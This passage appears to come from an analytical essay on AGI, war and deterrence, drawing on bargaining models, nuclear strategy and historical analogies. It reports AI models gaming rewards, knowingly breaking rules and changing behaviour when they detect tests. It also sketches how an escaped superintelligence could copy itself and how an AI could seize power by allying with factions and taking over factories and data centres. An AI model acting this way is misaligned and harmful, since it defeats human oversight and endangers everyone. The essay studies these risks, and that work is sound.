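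The balance of power ends up in the same place in both cases. With these numbers, the declining state fights only if its chance falls below about 0.23 in a single period. Robert Powell, another political scientist, made the general point in 2006 that a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even between states with complete information. The outcome depends on how far power shifts compared with what the rising state can hand over in the meantime.

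A historian who had seen only gradual declines might correctly conclude that declining powers have usually settled, but wrongly expect the same in a sudden decline. The rule that connects power to war would be unchanged, so this would not be a structural break in the strict sense. Power would just be shifting faster than in any recorded case. An analyst who understood why the earlier states settled could have predicted the war, but not by counting cases alone.

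This result is sensitive to the cost of war, however. If war cost each side 1.2 instead of 1, the best peaceful offer would be worth 3.88 and fighting only 3.8, so even the sudden decline would end peacefully. If war cost each side 6, fighting would be worth −1, and the declining state would do better to hand over the province without fighting. Nuclear war would surely be at least that destructive relative to the value of a province. The danger of a preventive war over AGI therefore depends heavily on whether nuclear weapons would still make war that destructive. It also depends on what the declining state thinks it will lose, since a government that expects its country to disappear has far more than a province at stake.

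### Promises from a future superpower

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could persuade rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They first consider the usual ways of making a promise credible, such as having the president make it in public so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation. But the penalty would have to deter a United States much more powerful than the one that made the promise. A penalty that looks enormous today might look trivial after AI had multiplied the economy.

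Patell and Guest call another difficulty "type shift". Models of signalling normally assume that a state's character stays fixed, so once it has shown restraint, its rival can relax. But governments change, and winning overwhelming power might itself change what leaders want. Among other remedies, they suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how AI models behave. Outsiders could in principle inspect these specifications, unlike a president's intentions, but the government that controlled the AI model could probably rewrite them quickly.

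They are more hopeful about cases where rivals are uncertain, and the example supports them. Suppose the declining state thinks its chance of winning could either fall to 0.2 next period or stay at 0.5. If the rival always offers as much as it credibly can, the declining state fights only when it is almost 90% sure of the fall. A promise can therefore prevent a war like this one without removing every doubt, as long as it lowers the declining state's expectation of disaster enough.

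### Could AGI disarm a nuclear power?

Thirty years after his article, Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to end mutual nuclear vulnerability. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. He deliberately uses "AGI" to cover everything from current AI to superintelligence.

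Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat its enemy's forces before it could destroy the cities behind them. A nuclear power can destroy the cities without defeating the forces first. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite safe from invasion. Fearon, like Clausewitz, compares conventional war between great powers to wrestling. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. So even if AGI overcame material limits and made one country's economy vastly larger than the rest, that country still could not safely conquer a nuclear power.

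To escape this, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its enemy's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers, and destroy them at almost the same moment. Decoys make that harder, and the defender can keep adding them. If the attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 hidden weapons, its chance of destroying all of them would be about 13% (0.99²⁰⁰). At 99.9% each, it would be 82%, leaving almost one chance in five that at least one weapon survives to be fired at a city. Fearon adds that no one could trust figures like these, because the attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody could rehearse it against the real target.

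My calculation above treats each weapon separately, and that may be too kind to the defender.

AI may be very good at finding flaws that all the weapons share, for instance in the system that transmits launch orders, and such a flaw might let an attacker disable them all at once. Fearon replies that governments can cut these systems off from outside networks much more thoroughly and back up encrypted messages with random codes printed on paper. He also thinks that any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

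He thinks a perfect missile defence is even less likely, because nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and they could bring in small bombs too. Russia, apparently worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo. If AI made it possible to find submarines anywhere in the oceans, they could move to lakes such as Superior or Baikal, beyond the reach of enemy submarine hunters.

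Fearon dismisses scenarios in which AGI can do anything that physics allows, because no government could plan against that. He looks for limits that would apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private, a machine can't predict the choice before the order goes out. He concedes that an AGI able to brainwash a country's leaders would defeat his countermeasures, but suspects that nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor concern.

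Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, are less sure. They take seriously a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligence could locate an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. But they also point out that nuclear weapons can be simple, since the first bombs contained no computers, and that submarines are hard to detect because churning seawater limits how far useful sound can travel.

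They worry most about what frightened governments would do to keep their deterrent. The United States might give more people the authority to launch in case drones assassinated the president. More countries might build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. A weak state might even threaten to cause a nuclear winter by setting off a hidden stockpile on its own soil, though this threat may be weaker than it sounds because most models of nuclear winter depend on smoke from burning cities. All these steps would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, and Fearon's smuggled bombs have the same drawback. Mutual vulnerability could therefore survive AGI but become much more dangerous.

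Goldstein and Salib also point out that nuclear deterrence has large gaps. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities for Ukraine. A country with AGI might win one proxy war after another without threatening a nuclear rival's home territory. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a state seize marginal territory, but he guesses that it would favour the defence, since attackers have to cross open ground under improved surveillance. Payne expected it to favour the offence. Neither has much evidence, and the balance may well differ between land, sea and cyberspace.

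### Research time and building time

Fearon's countermeasures would take time. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, doubt that there will be enough of it. In their account, defence planners must ensure that their country can build and modify its weapons as quickly as science gives its enemies new ways to defeat them.

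Nuclear forces change slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. AI can speed up science much faster than that, and Generous and colleagues use the prediction of protein structures as an example. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, researchers would have needed until the 2070s to reach the level that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years.

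AI also makes it affordable to pursue ideas that are unlikely to work. Generous and colleagues estimate that a small team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars for each promising idea about how to break a code, whereas AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. This works only if someone can check cheaply whether an idea succeeds, as when a computer confirms in moments that it has factored a number. They include new methods of detecting submarines among the problems of this kind, which seems doubtful, because a navy could confirm that a sensor finds every Russian submarine only by trying it at sea against crews trying to hide. Fearon's point about untestable first strikes applies fully here.

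The attacker also needs time to build and deploy hardware. If AI designed a better sensor tomorrow, the attacker would still have to manufacture it and spread copies across an ocean, and a rival would probably notice. Many countermeasures take less time than building a new submarine. A government can move launchers, put bombers in the air or deploy decoys within days or months. The risk that an attacker could move faster than a defender is most worrying for cyberattacks, which need little construction, and for small arsenals with few places to hide.

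Generous and colleagues reach conclusions closer to Fearon's than their warnings suggest. They think the United States could probably always keep some way to retaliate if it prepared a wide variety of weapons, including types it had developed but never deployed, though they admit this might start a destabilising arms race. They also write that, as far as they know, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that threatened American military superiority. Their main recommendation is a large computing facility for the national laboratories, so they have an institutional interest in raising the alarm, but the figures on submarines and warheads don't depend on that interest.

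On this evidence, AGI is unlikely to let one superpower safely disarm another, at least while both keep adapting, but it could leave a government doubting its own deterrent for months or years at a time. Fearon's 1995 article shows how such doubts can lead to war. Let f be a state's chance of winning if it strikes first and s its chance if the enemy does. Once f − s is greater than the combined costs of war, no peaceful deal is safe, because at least one side would rather attack than wait. Nuclear retaliation normally makes those costs too large for this to happen. A first strike that seemed likely to prevent retaliation would raise f and cut the attacker's costs. Fearon doubts that leaders would calmly plan such a strike, but he worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to launch one.

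### Beliefs and speed

That fear does not have to be well founded. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. In the province example, the declining state acts on the decline it expects. If Chinese leaders believed that American AGI would soon neutralise their missiles, Fearon's demonstration that it could not would help only if it persuaded them. Mueller compares their possible desperation to Japan's in 1941, when its leaders chose a disastrous war over a status quo they found intolerable.

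Mueller still thinks deterrence would usually hold, because leaders rarely take large risks knowingly and China might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them. He is more concerned about small attacks that a government could deny, such as sabotage or the assassination of researchers, because threats of retaliation do little to deter an attacker who expects to stay hidden. He advises whoever is leading the race not to oversell AGI's military potential, but the companies building it have a strong incentive to do so because grand predictions attract investors.

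Two other contributors to the collection disagree about whether faster progress would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when nobody knows how much progress a rival has made. She would like governments to get through this period quickly and openly, publishing test results and letting others see roughly how much computing power they use. She hopes AGI would then help by simulating how each side might react in a crisis. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed is the danger. Competing companies already cut corners on safety, and the strategic situation could change within weeks. He fears a "flash war" between automated systems, which would escalate before people understood what was happening, like a stock market crash set off by trading programs.

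Kreps and Brundage are partly talking about different speeds of progress. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so what she calls fast could be slower than anything Brundage has in mind. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

Fearon's model helps to separate their arguments, because Kreps is mostly trying to solve the problem of private information, while Brundage's preventive war comes from the commitment problem. Openness solves only the first problem. The two states in the example knew everything about each other, and the sudden decline still led to war. Openness could even make war more likely, since a state that would hold back when it was 80% sure of its decline would fight once it was certain. Kreps's proposal makes most sense if progress is visible and power shifts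 in steps small enough for governments to renegotiate after each one, but racing would make those steps larger.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that fears a rival's sudden leap could threaten to stop it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025, calling it "mutual assured AI malfunction" after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert interference in model training and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. States would expect this response and so be deterred from trying.

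In the bargaining example, sabotage would remove the reason for a preventive war if it could turn a sudden decline into a gradual one, and it would do far less harm than the war. But it is unclear whether anyone could carry it out. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, summarises objections that he and two RAND colleagues, including Mueller, had raised earlier. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither could be sure how far the other had progressed, and there is no obvious point at which to strike. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could probably block it. Meanwhile, each side would be close to paranoid about the other.

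Mazarr also thinks the proposal reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, while sabotage works only if each side can gain by doing so. This is a good criticism of the analogy, though a government might reply that wrecking a training run is hardly comparable to destroying a city. Mueller's chapter raises another problem, which applies to small attacks. A state that is losing the race might welcome mutual sabotage if its rival had more to lose, so threatening to retaliate in kind would not deter it.

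Mazarr would prefer the two powers to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence, keep pace technologically, and above all make their societies and data centres hard to cripple. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country control of the rest. If he is right, the example predicts peace without sabotage. His plan is weaker if the steps are large, because promises would then face the problems that Patell and Guest describe, and keeping up might be impossible. Hendrycks and a co-author had already argued in 2025 that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them. The two camps disagree about the speed of AI progress at least as much as about deterrence, and the models cannot show who is right about the speed.

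### When the machine is the rival

Most of these arguments assume that the state that wins the race will control what it has built, though Brundage and Hendrycks both warn that it might not. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that an AI race carries three risks. Strategists know two of them from earlier arms races, that a country could be overtaken by its rival and that the race could set off a war. The third is new, and they think it could be the worst. People could lose control of superintelligence, and then the state that built it first would not really have won.

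They explain this through the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train models with rewards that only approximate what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn those rewards. Some have knowingly broken rules to do so. A model may also behave well for reasons its developers cannot see, then behave differently in a new situation. The best systems can often detect tests and sometimes adjust their behaviour in response, which makes good test results less reassuring.

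Fearon mostly leaves aside artificial agents that threaten security by themselves. He says he has no considered view on them, and he doubts that defining a superintelligence nobody can yet conceive of is useful. Rendall and colleagues answer that something can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is fair, but it doesn't show how probable the danger is. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also quote a review from the same year that found nobody could be extremely confident about the risk either way.

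Their argument is stronger when they connect the risk to the race. A government that fears defeat has less time for safety research and more reason to keep its work secret. It may also accept a risk of losing control that it would otherwise reject. The least cautious competitor could then decide the outcome for everyone. Aschenbrenner argued that a comfortable American lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe, but this assumes that Washington would use the lead to improve safety and that China would not attack first. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that China is racing, and worry that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

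The older models offer some hope here. Neither of two rival states gains if the other loses control of a superintelligence, whereas in a fight over a province one side's gain is the other's loss. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues think governments have the same reason to share methods of aligning AI, even if they agree on nothing else.

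Deterrence might be of little use once a superintelligence had escaped. Generous and colleagues warn that such a system might not respond to threats at all, particularly if it could copy itself and secure its own electricity and computing power. A peaceful bargain would still exist, as it always does in Fearon's model, but it might offer people very little. If a machine had a 99% chance of defeating humanity and would lose only 1% of everything at stake by fighting, the bargain would leave people with at most 2%. They would also have to trust the machine to keep its word as it grew stronger.

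## Historical cases: how earlier technologies changed war

Past technologies provide real numbers for how fast power moves from one state to another, whereas the bargaining examples used invented ones. Writers on AI most often cite the spread of electricity through armies and navies, the defeat of Iraq in 1991, and the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru. They draw opposite conclusions from these episodes, partly because they disagree about what a historical case can prove.

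### What one case can prove

In his 1961 lecture *The Use and Abuse of Military History*, the British historian Michael Howard explained how people misread past wars. He had fought in Italy as an infantry officer and then helped write his regiment's history, so he knew how poor the records were. Units often wrote up their war diaries long after the action. Historians have to make an orderly story out of such records, and a reader who draws lessons from that order may be learning from something the historian added.

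Kitchen and Mitchell (2022), in *Michael Howard and the Historian's Craft*, point out that people mostly remember Michael Howard's lecture for three rules that take up less than a quarter of it. Officers should study military history in width, over a long enough period to see what changes and what doesn't. They should also study it in depth, reading many kinds of sources on one campaign until it no longer looks tidy, and in context, because armies come out of particular societies. Howard himself saw the same excessive concern with security in the Austrian generals who lost to Napoleon in 1796 and the British generals who lost to Rommel in 1941, but he was wary of using such patterns to predict. Years later, when young officers wanted lessons from the Italian campaign he had fought in, he passed on a German general's joke that the only one was not to invade Italy from the bottom.

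Clausewitz wrote that a historical example can explain an idea, show how the idea applies, prove that something is possible, or support a general doctrine. One case is enough to prove that something is possible, but not to show how often it happens. To support a disputed doctrine, Clausewitz preferred one event described in full detail to ten mentioned briefly, because an event described without detail can be used to support opposite views.

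War Room, published by the US Army War College, criticizes military analysts for often drawing their evidence from a handful of famous episodes, such as Desert Storm, whose lessons historians still dispute. The usual argument is that some past army won because it learned, or lost because it didn't, and that a present army will do the same.

### Electricity

Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, chose electricity as their case because people so often compare AI to it and because strategists had hardly studied it. They found that a review of 60 cases of military innovation did not mention electricity. They stress that a general-purpose technology needs other inventions before it brings benefits. They therefore expect such a technology to change armies through many separate improvements and to strengthen them indirectly by making industry more productive, with both effects taking decades.

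Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to be redesigned around it. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts gained very little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, since engineers could then arrange the machines to suit the work. In American manufacturing, electric motors provided less than 5% of installed horsepower in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Electricity's full effect on productivity came in the 1920s, about four decades after the first practical generators and light bulbs.

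Armed forces were also slow to adopt new technology. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet carried wireless sets by 1900. Radio first played a part in a war in 1904, when Russia fought Japan. By 1914 the Royal Navy had a patchy global radio network, but the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The Royal Navy began firing its guns electrically in the early 1870s, yet in 1914 only about half its battle fleet could fire all its main guns together from one central position.

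Ding and Dafoe blame much of this delay on skills and organisation. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor, proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the United States formed one only when it went to war with Spain eight years later. Sailors who became good with electricity tended to leave for better jobs ashore. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to fit it into its operations, partly because captains used to full command at sea did not want to take orders from an office on land.

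People also failed to predict how electricity would change war. Popular writers expected rays that would destroy whole armies, but electricity mainly affected war through communications. Even Fiske, who understood the subject as well as anyone, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into one. He replied that radio was more promising for detecting things than for destroying them, and the work on detection led to radar.

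The industrial part of the argument is about material limits. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building about 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe say that cheap electricity drove surges like this one. That seems too strong, because Britain also redirected enormous amounts of labour and money into aircraft. But the factories could hardly have built so many without electric power, and a country with a weak electrical industry had trouble using the technology at all.

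The Russian navy jammed Japanese radio in 1904, in one of the first acts of electronic warfare. But ten years later, at the Battle of Tannenberg, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones, and Russian troops sent marching orders by radio that the Germans could read. The Germans captured about 100,000 men. The Russian military had been trying for decades to promote electrification, but the country had few trained electricians and no leading electrical company, and it bought essential parts abroad.

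Russia was poorer than Britain in almost every respect, so its backwardness in electricity might reflect general poverty or a conservative officer corps. To test this, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which are not a general-purpose technology. Russia entered the war with 18 diesel-electric submarines, some as good as any foreign boat, which suggests that its navy could adopt a new weapon that required only a fairly small group of specialists. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because Russian submarines relied on German diesel engines and suffered when the war cut off the supply.

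Electricity is good evidence for slow adoption and for material limits. It is also some evidence for counteraction, since navies were jamming radio within a few years of installing it. By one estimate, Allied countermeasures in the Second World War cut the effectiveness of German anti-aircraft fire by 70 to 75%. But Ding and Dafoe admit that they can't generalise far from a single technology.

They apply it to AI cautiously. They expect AI's military importance to come less from autonomous weapons than from improvements in logistics, intelligence, communications and manufacturing. They think a broad supply of ordinary AI engineers will matter more to an army than a few star researchers. They also doubt that China could leapfrog the United States with one clever weapon.

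Ding and Dafoe's best-known estimate is that AI's largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s, if AI follows electricity's timetable and its starting point is the advances in deep learning of the early 2010s. The estimate depends a good deal on which dates one picks. The Royal Navy's network in 1914 came 26 years after Hertz's demonstration, and the same interval for AI would end in the late 2030s. Ding and Dafoe also mention evidence that each new general-purpose technology has raised productivity sooner than the one before. They recommend deep scepticism towards anyone who claims to know AI's ultimate strategic effects this early, and the same scepticism should apply to a date in the 2050s.

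### The Gulf War and the list of revolutions

In early 1991 a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait after six weeks of bombing and four days of ground fighting. Many forecasters had expected thousands of deaths, but of about 795,000 coalition troops, some 240 died in combat, or fewer than one in 3,000. The low death toll and the television footage of guided bombs flying through chosen windows naturally suggested that new technology had changed war.

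The idea that a period of major change in warfare had begun predates the Gulf War. The foreword to Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, an assessment for the Pentagon that first appeared in 1992, traces American interest in the idea to Soviet writings of the 1970s. Andrew Krepinevich's later article in The National Interest, *Cavalry to Computer*, lists as many as ten military revolutions since the fourteenth century. It defines a military revolution as new technology combined with new ways of fighting and new organisations, producing a dramatic rise in military effectiveness, often tenfold or more. Modern War Institute's *On the Precipice of a New Era of Warfare* explains that the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray reserve "military revolution" for changes that also remake states and societies, and call changes within armed forces "revolutions in military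 affairs". By their definitions, the Gulf War was at most a revolution in military affairs, while people who expect transformative AI are usually predicting a military revolution.

Much of the list alternates between advances in attack and advances in defence. English archers and Swiss pikemen ended the dominance of armoured cavalry. In the 1420s cannon began to knock down the walls of besieged cities, and heavy guns later turned sailing ships into artillery platforms. Engineers responded to cannon by building low, thick fortresses that could take months or years to capture. Muskets and drilled infantry came next, followed by Napoleon's mass armies, which were so large that some troops could surround a fortress while the rest marched on. In the nineteenth century, railways, telegraphs and rifled guns transformed war on land, and steam and steel transformed it at sea. Tanks, aircraft and radio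 transformed war again between the world wars, and nuclear weapons are the last of the ten.

Clausewitz's warning about examples that a writer only touches on applies to the essay's list of ten revolutions across seven centuries, which few readers could check. The essay says Venetian ships overwhelmingly beat the Turks at Preveza, but the Ottoman fleet won that battle, in 1538, against the Venetians and their allies. The mistake doesn't ruin the list, and it may come from one big Venetian sailing ship that did hold off many galleys for hours. The list also includes only technologies that transformed war, so it can't show how often promising ones failed to.

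Krepinevich's conclusions from the list are more careful than most commentary on the Gulf War. He argues that technology only makes a military revolution possible, and that the major powers have usually all obtained it fairly quickly but differed in how they used it. In 1940 the British and French had about as many tanks as the Germans, of similar quality, but the Germans had worked out how to use tanks, aircraft and radios together, and France fell in six weeks.

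Krepinevich also found that early advantages have become shorter. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, the ship made every other battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, but German shipyards had partly closed the gap by 1910. This supports counteraction as a rule about the system of states as a whole, but a single state can be defeated before others catch up. In the Second World War, Germany had occupied France for years by the time other countries learned to match German methods. Krepinevich asks whether "fairly quickly" is quick enough, and the same question applies to any response to an AI lead.

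Material limits show up over longer periods. Before the Second World War, Japan built a first-rate naval air force with an economy less than a fifth the size of America's. Japan won major victories for about six months, but could not replace its losses as fast as the Americans.

Krepinevich denied that the Gulf War was a military revolution. American planes had dropped about 9,000 laser-guided bombs on South-East Asia in 1972, roughly as many as in the Gulf, and US forces fought in 1991 without dramatically new doctrine or organisation. He compared the war to the Battle of Cambrai in 1917, which foreshadowed the tank warfare of 1940 but was not a reliable guide to it. Nearly 500 British tanks broke the German line at Cambrai on a 12-kilometre front within hours, but the British had no plan for what to do next.

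The American defence analyst Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology explained the victors' tiny losses only in combination with Iraqi mistakes. His main case was the Battle of 73 Easting, where American armoured cavalry ran into a Republican Guard brigade during a sandstorm on 26 February. One American troop destroyed 28 tanks in 23 minutes without losing any of its own. Thermal sights let its crews see through the blowing sand, but the Iraqis had also failed to post proper lookouts, so the attack surprised them. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles did not stop American shells and made the tanks easier to spot.

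Simple algebra shows why observers misread the Gulf War. Let T be 1 if the attacker has the better technology and E be 1 if the defender makes serious errors, and let each be 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker's advantage is a + bT + cE + dTE. In the Gulf both T and E were 1, so the war showed only the total, a + b + c + d. People who credited technology assumed that nearly all of it was b, which the United States could count on against anyone. Biddle argues that a large part was d, which disappears when the defender is competent. One war gives a single number for four unknowns, so even a war this one-sided can't settle the matter.

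Biddle tried to address this in two ways. He compared units within the war and found that US Marines in older tanks also suffered very few losses. He also used computer simulations of 73 Easting, built from an unusually detailed record of the battle. In these simulations, American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis prepared their positions properly, and also if the Americans lacked their advanced equipment. These results are suggestive rather than conclusive, because a simulation reflects the assumptions of the people who write it. Some critics thought Biddle gave the air campaign too little credit. Others, including the political scientist Daryl Press, argued that American skill would have been enough even without the technology. None of these positions supports the popular view that technology alone won the war.

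That view was still influential. Admiral William Owens, who became vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in 1994, believed that networks of sensors could lift the fog of war from an entire battlefield. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with a much smaller force than in 1991 and took Baghdad in three weeks. Insurgents then avoided open battle and killed American soldiers with home-made bombs under the roads. The sensors and precision weapons still worked, but the enemy no longer presented the targets those systems were built for.

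The Gulf War therefore provides evidence of counteraction, though mainly through what opponents did in the following years, since Iraq did not adapt in time during the war. It also provides some evidence of slow adoption, because the Americans had dropped guided bombs for two decades before the war made the weapons famous, and had trained intensively in the Californian desert for much of the 1980s. It provides little evidence about material limits, because the coalition had few shortages.

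The useful lesson for AI is that if one side's AI-directed forces crush an opponent, observers should ask whether a competent enemy with similar equipment would have done better. The answer may be less comforting than Biddle's, because AI could alter E as well as T. A defender with a good AI adviser might dig in its tanks correctly. An attacker's AI might find mistakes by the defender that no human staff would notice, or trick the defender into making more.

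### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell within two and a half years. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in front of his own army at Cajamarca in Peru. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, cited both conquests as precedents in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. The third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander who seized several of the main ports of the Indian Ocean with a few thousand men at most.

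Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it first became enormously more advanced than everyone else or controlled a large part of the economy. The conquistadors had neither advantage. They commanded a tiny fraction of the world's resources. Their technology was better than their opponents', but this was long before the Industrial Revolution, and he did not think the gap was huge. They also knew almost nothing about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. He concluded that a small force with somewhat better technology, strategy and diplomacy can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, and that an AI might do the same in moderately favourable circumstances.

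This is Clausewitz's third use of an example, to prove that something is possible. One case would be enough if it fit Kokotajlo's description, but historians doubt that it does. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), names disease and divisions among the native peoples as the main causes, ahead of Spanish steel. Ross Hassig's military history of the conquest of Mexico presents it largely as a war between indigenous states in which the Spaniards tipped the balance.

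Events in Mexico bear much of this out. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, fought Cortés at first and then joined him. When the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan in the summer of 1520, he lost hundreds of Spaniards and probably even more Tlaxcalans. The survivors retreated to Tlaxcala, whose leaders could have killed them but chose not to. Smallpox reached the capital that autumn and killed the new Aztec ruler and a great many of his people. At the final siege in 1521, Cortés had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of indigenous allies, perhaps well over a hundred thousand. Thousands of porters had carried the parts of his warships over the mountains to the lake around the city.

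Peru was in a similar condition. An epidemic, possibly of smallpox, had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir a few years before. Atahualpa, another of the emperor's sons, had just won a civil war against his brother but had not yet consolidated his rule. Peoples the Incas had recently conquered, such as the Cañari, sided with the Spaniards. Pizarro also knew how Cortés had gained control of Tenochtitlan by seizing its ruler, while Atahualpa had never heard of Cortés.

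In response to objections about disease, Kokotajlo added that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. He can partly answer those objections with the Portuguese case, because Old World diseases were already present around the Indian Ocean. But Albuquerque mostly took ports that he could supply and defend by sea, and he failed to take Aden in 1513. In *Thoughts on RMAs and the Rise of the West*, the historian Murray credits revolutions in military affairs with a powerful influence on Western expansion, but he still dates Western dominance of the global commons to the eighteenth century, about two hundred years after Albuquerque.

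The allies are a more complicated objection than the disease. They show that 500 men did not conquer an empire alone. But Kokotajlo had counted diplomacy among the conquerors' advantages, and recruiting a hundred thousand soldiers from people they intended to rule took considerable diplomacy. An AI without an army might likewise offer its services to a government or faction that wanted help against a rival. Tlaxcala's leaders had sensible reasons to accept such an offer. They defeated their worst enemy and gained some lasting privileges, but they lost their independence because the ally they had strengthened soon became too powerful for them to enforce an equal bargain. This is the commitment problem from the previous section, and the analogy with AI seems uncomfortably close here.

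Technology also mattered more than some accounts of the Spaniards' local allies suggest. Camilla Townsend, a historian who works from sources in the Aztecs' language, gives it considerable weight, and John Guilmartin argued that steel weapons and horses let small groups of Spaniards beat far larger Inca forces in open country. The Tlaxcalans, who became Cortés's allies, had failed to defeat the Aztecs for generations before he arrived. As in the Gulf War example, the interaction between technology and local conditions may have mattered more than either alone.

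Other Spanish expeditions fared much worse. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had outmanoeuvred in Mexico, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four members of the expedition survived. Hernando de Soto, a veteran of Peru, wandered for three years through what is now the American South before he died of fever by the Mississippi. In Chile the Mapuche learned to fight on horseback, killed the Spanish governor in 1553, and kept most of their territory for another three centuries. Looking only at the two most successful expeditions can show that a small force may topple an empire, but it can't show that such an outcome is likely.

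Of the three cases, the conquests fit counteraction least well, though the losers did adapt. The Aztecs drove stakes into the lake bed to trap Cortés's ships and made lances out of captured Spanish swords. In 1536 the Incas, who had lost every open battle, began ambushing Spanish columns in mountain gorges and rolling boulders onto them. They held out in the forests of Vilcabamba until 1572. These were good tactics, and the defenders adopted them within months or a few years. But by then the Spaniards already had allies, reinforcements were arriving by sea, and the defenders had lost too many people and too much territory for tactics to save them.

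Spain had material limits and could never have shipped an army of a hundred thousand across the Atlantic. The conquerors got round those limits by taking over other people's soldiers, porters and food. An AI might try something similar by taking over existing factories and data centres instead of building its own. The conquests provide little evidence about how slowly armies adopt new technology, because the Spaniards arrived with weapons and methods that Europeans had been practising for decades.

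### If machines did the adapting

Ding and Dafoe assume that people have to do the adapting, such as redesigning the factory, training the electricians and persuading the captains. They note that AI differs from electricity because some AI systems can act autonomously, but they don't examine how this would affect the delay. Iskander Rehman, a historian of strategy, goes further in Engelsberg Ideas' *Making sense of the AI revolution*, arguing that superintelligence would be closer to a new species than to another general-purpose technology. He still sees value in analogies with the printing press or the steam engine, for finding questions rather than answers. One question that electricity raises is how much of the forty years people spent learning and arguing, and how much they spent building.

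Suppose, for illustration, that an armed force needs 15 years to discover what a technology is good for, 15 more to train people and overcome resistance, and 10 to build the equipment. If AI made the first two steps ten times faster, the total delay would fall from 40 years to 13. If it made them a hundred times faster, the delay would still be about 10.3 years, because building the equipment would take almost all of that time. AI that also sped up construction would shorten the delay further, but new factories would need machine tools and electricity from existing industry.

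Some uses of AI require building very little. Radio required new equipment in every ship, but an army that already has computers and drones can install better software on thousands of them in a day. Warships would still take years to build, so an analyst who used one date for AI's effect on "war" would be averaging very different timescales.

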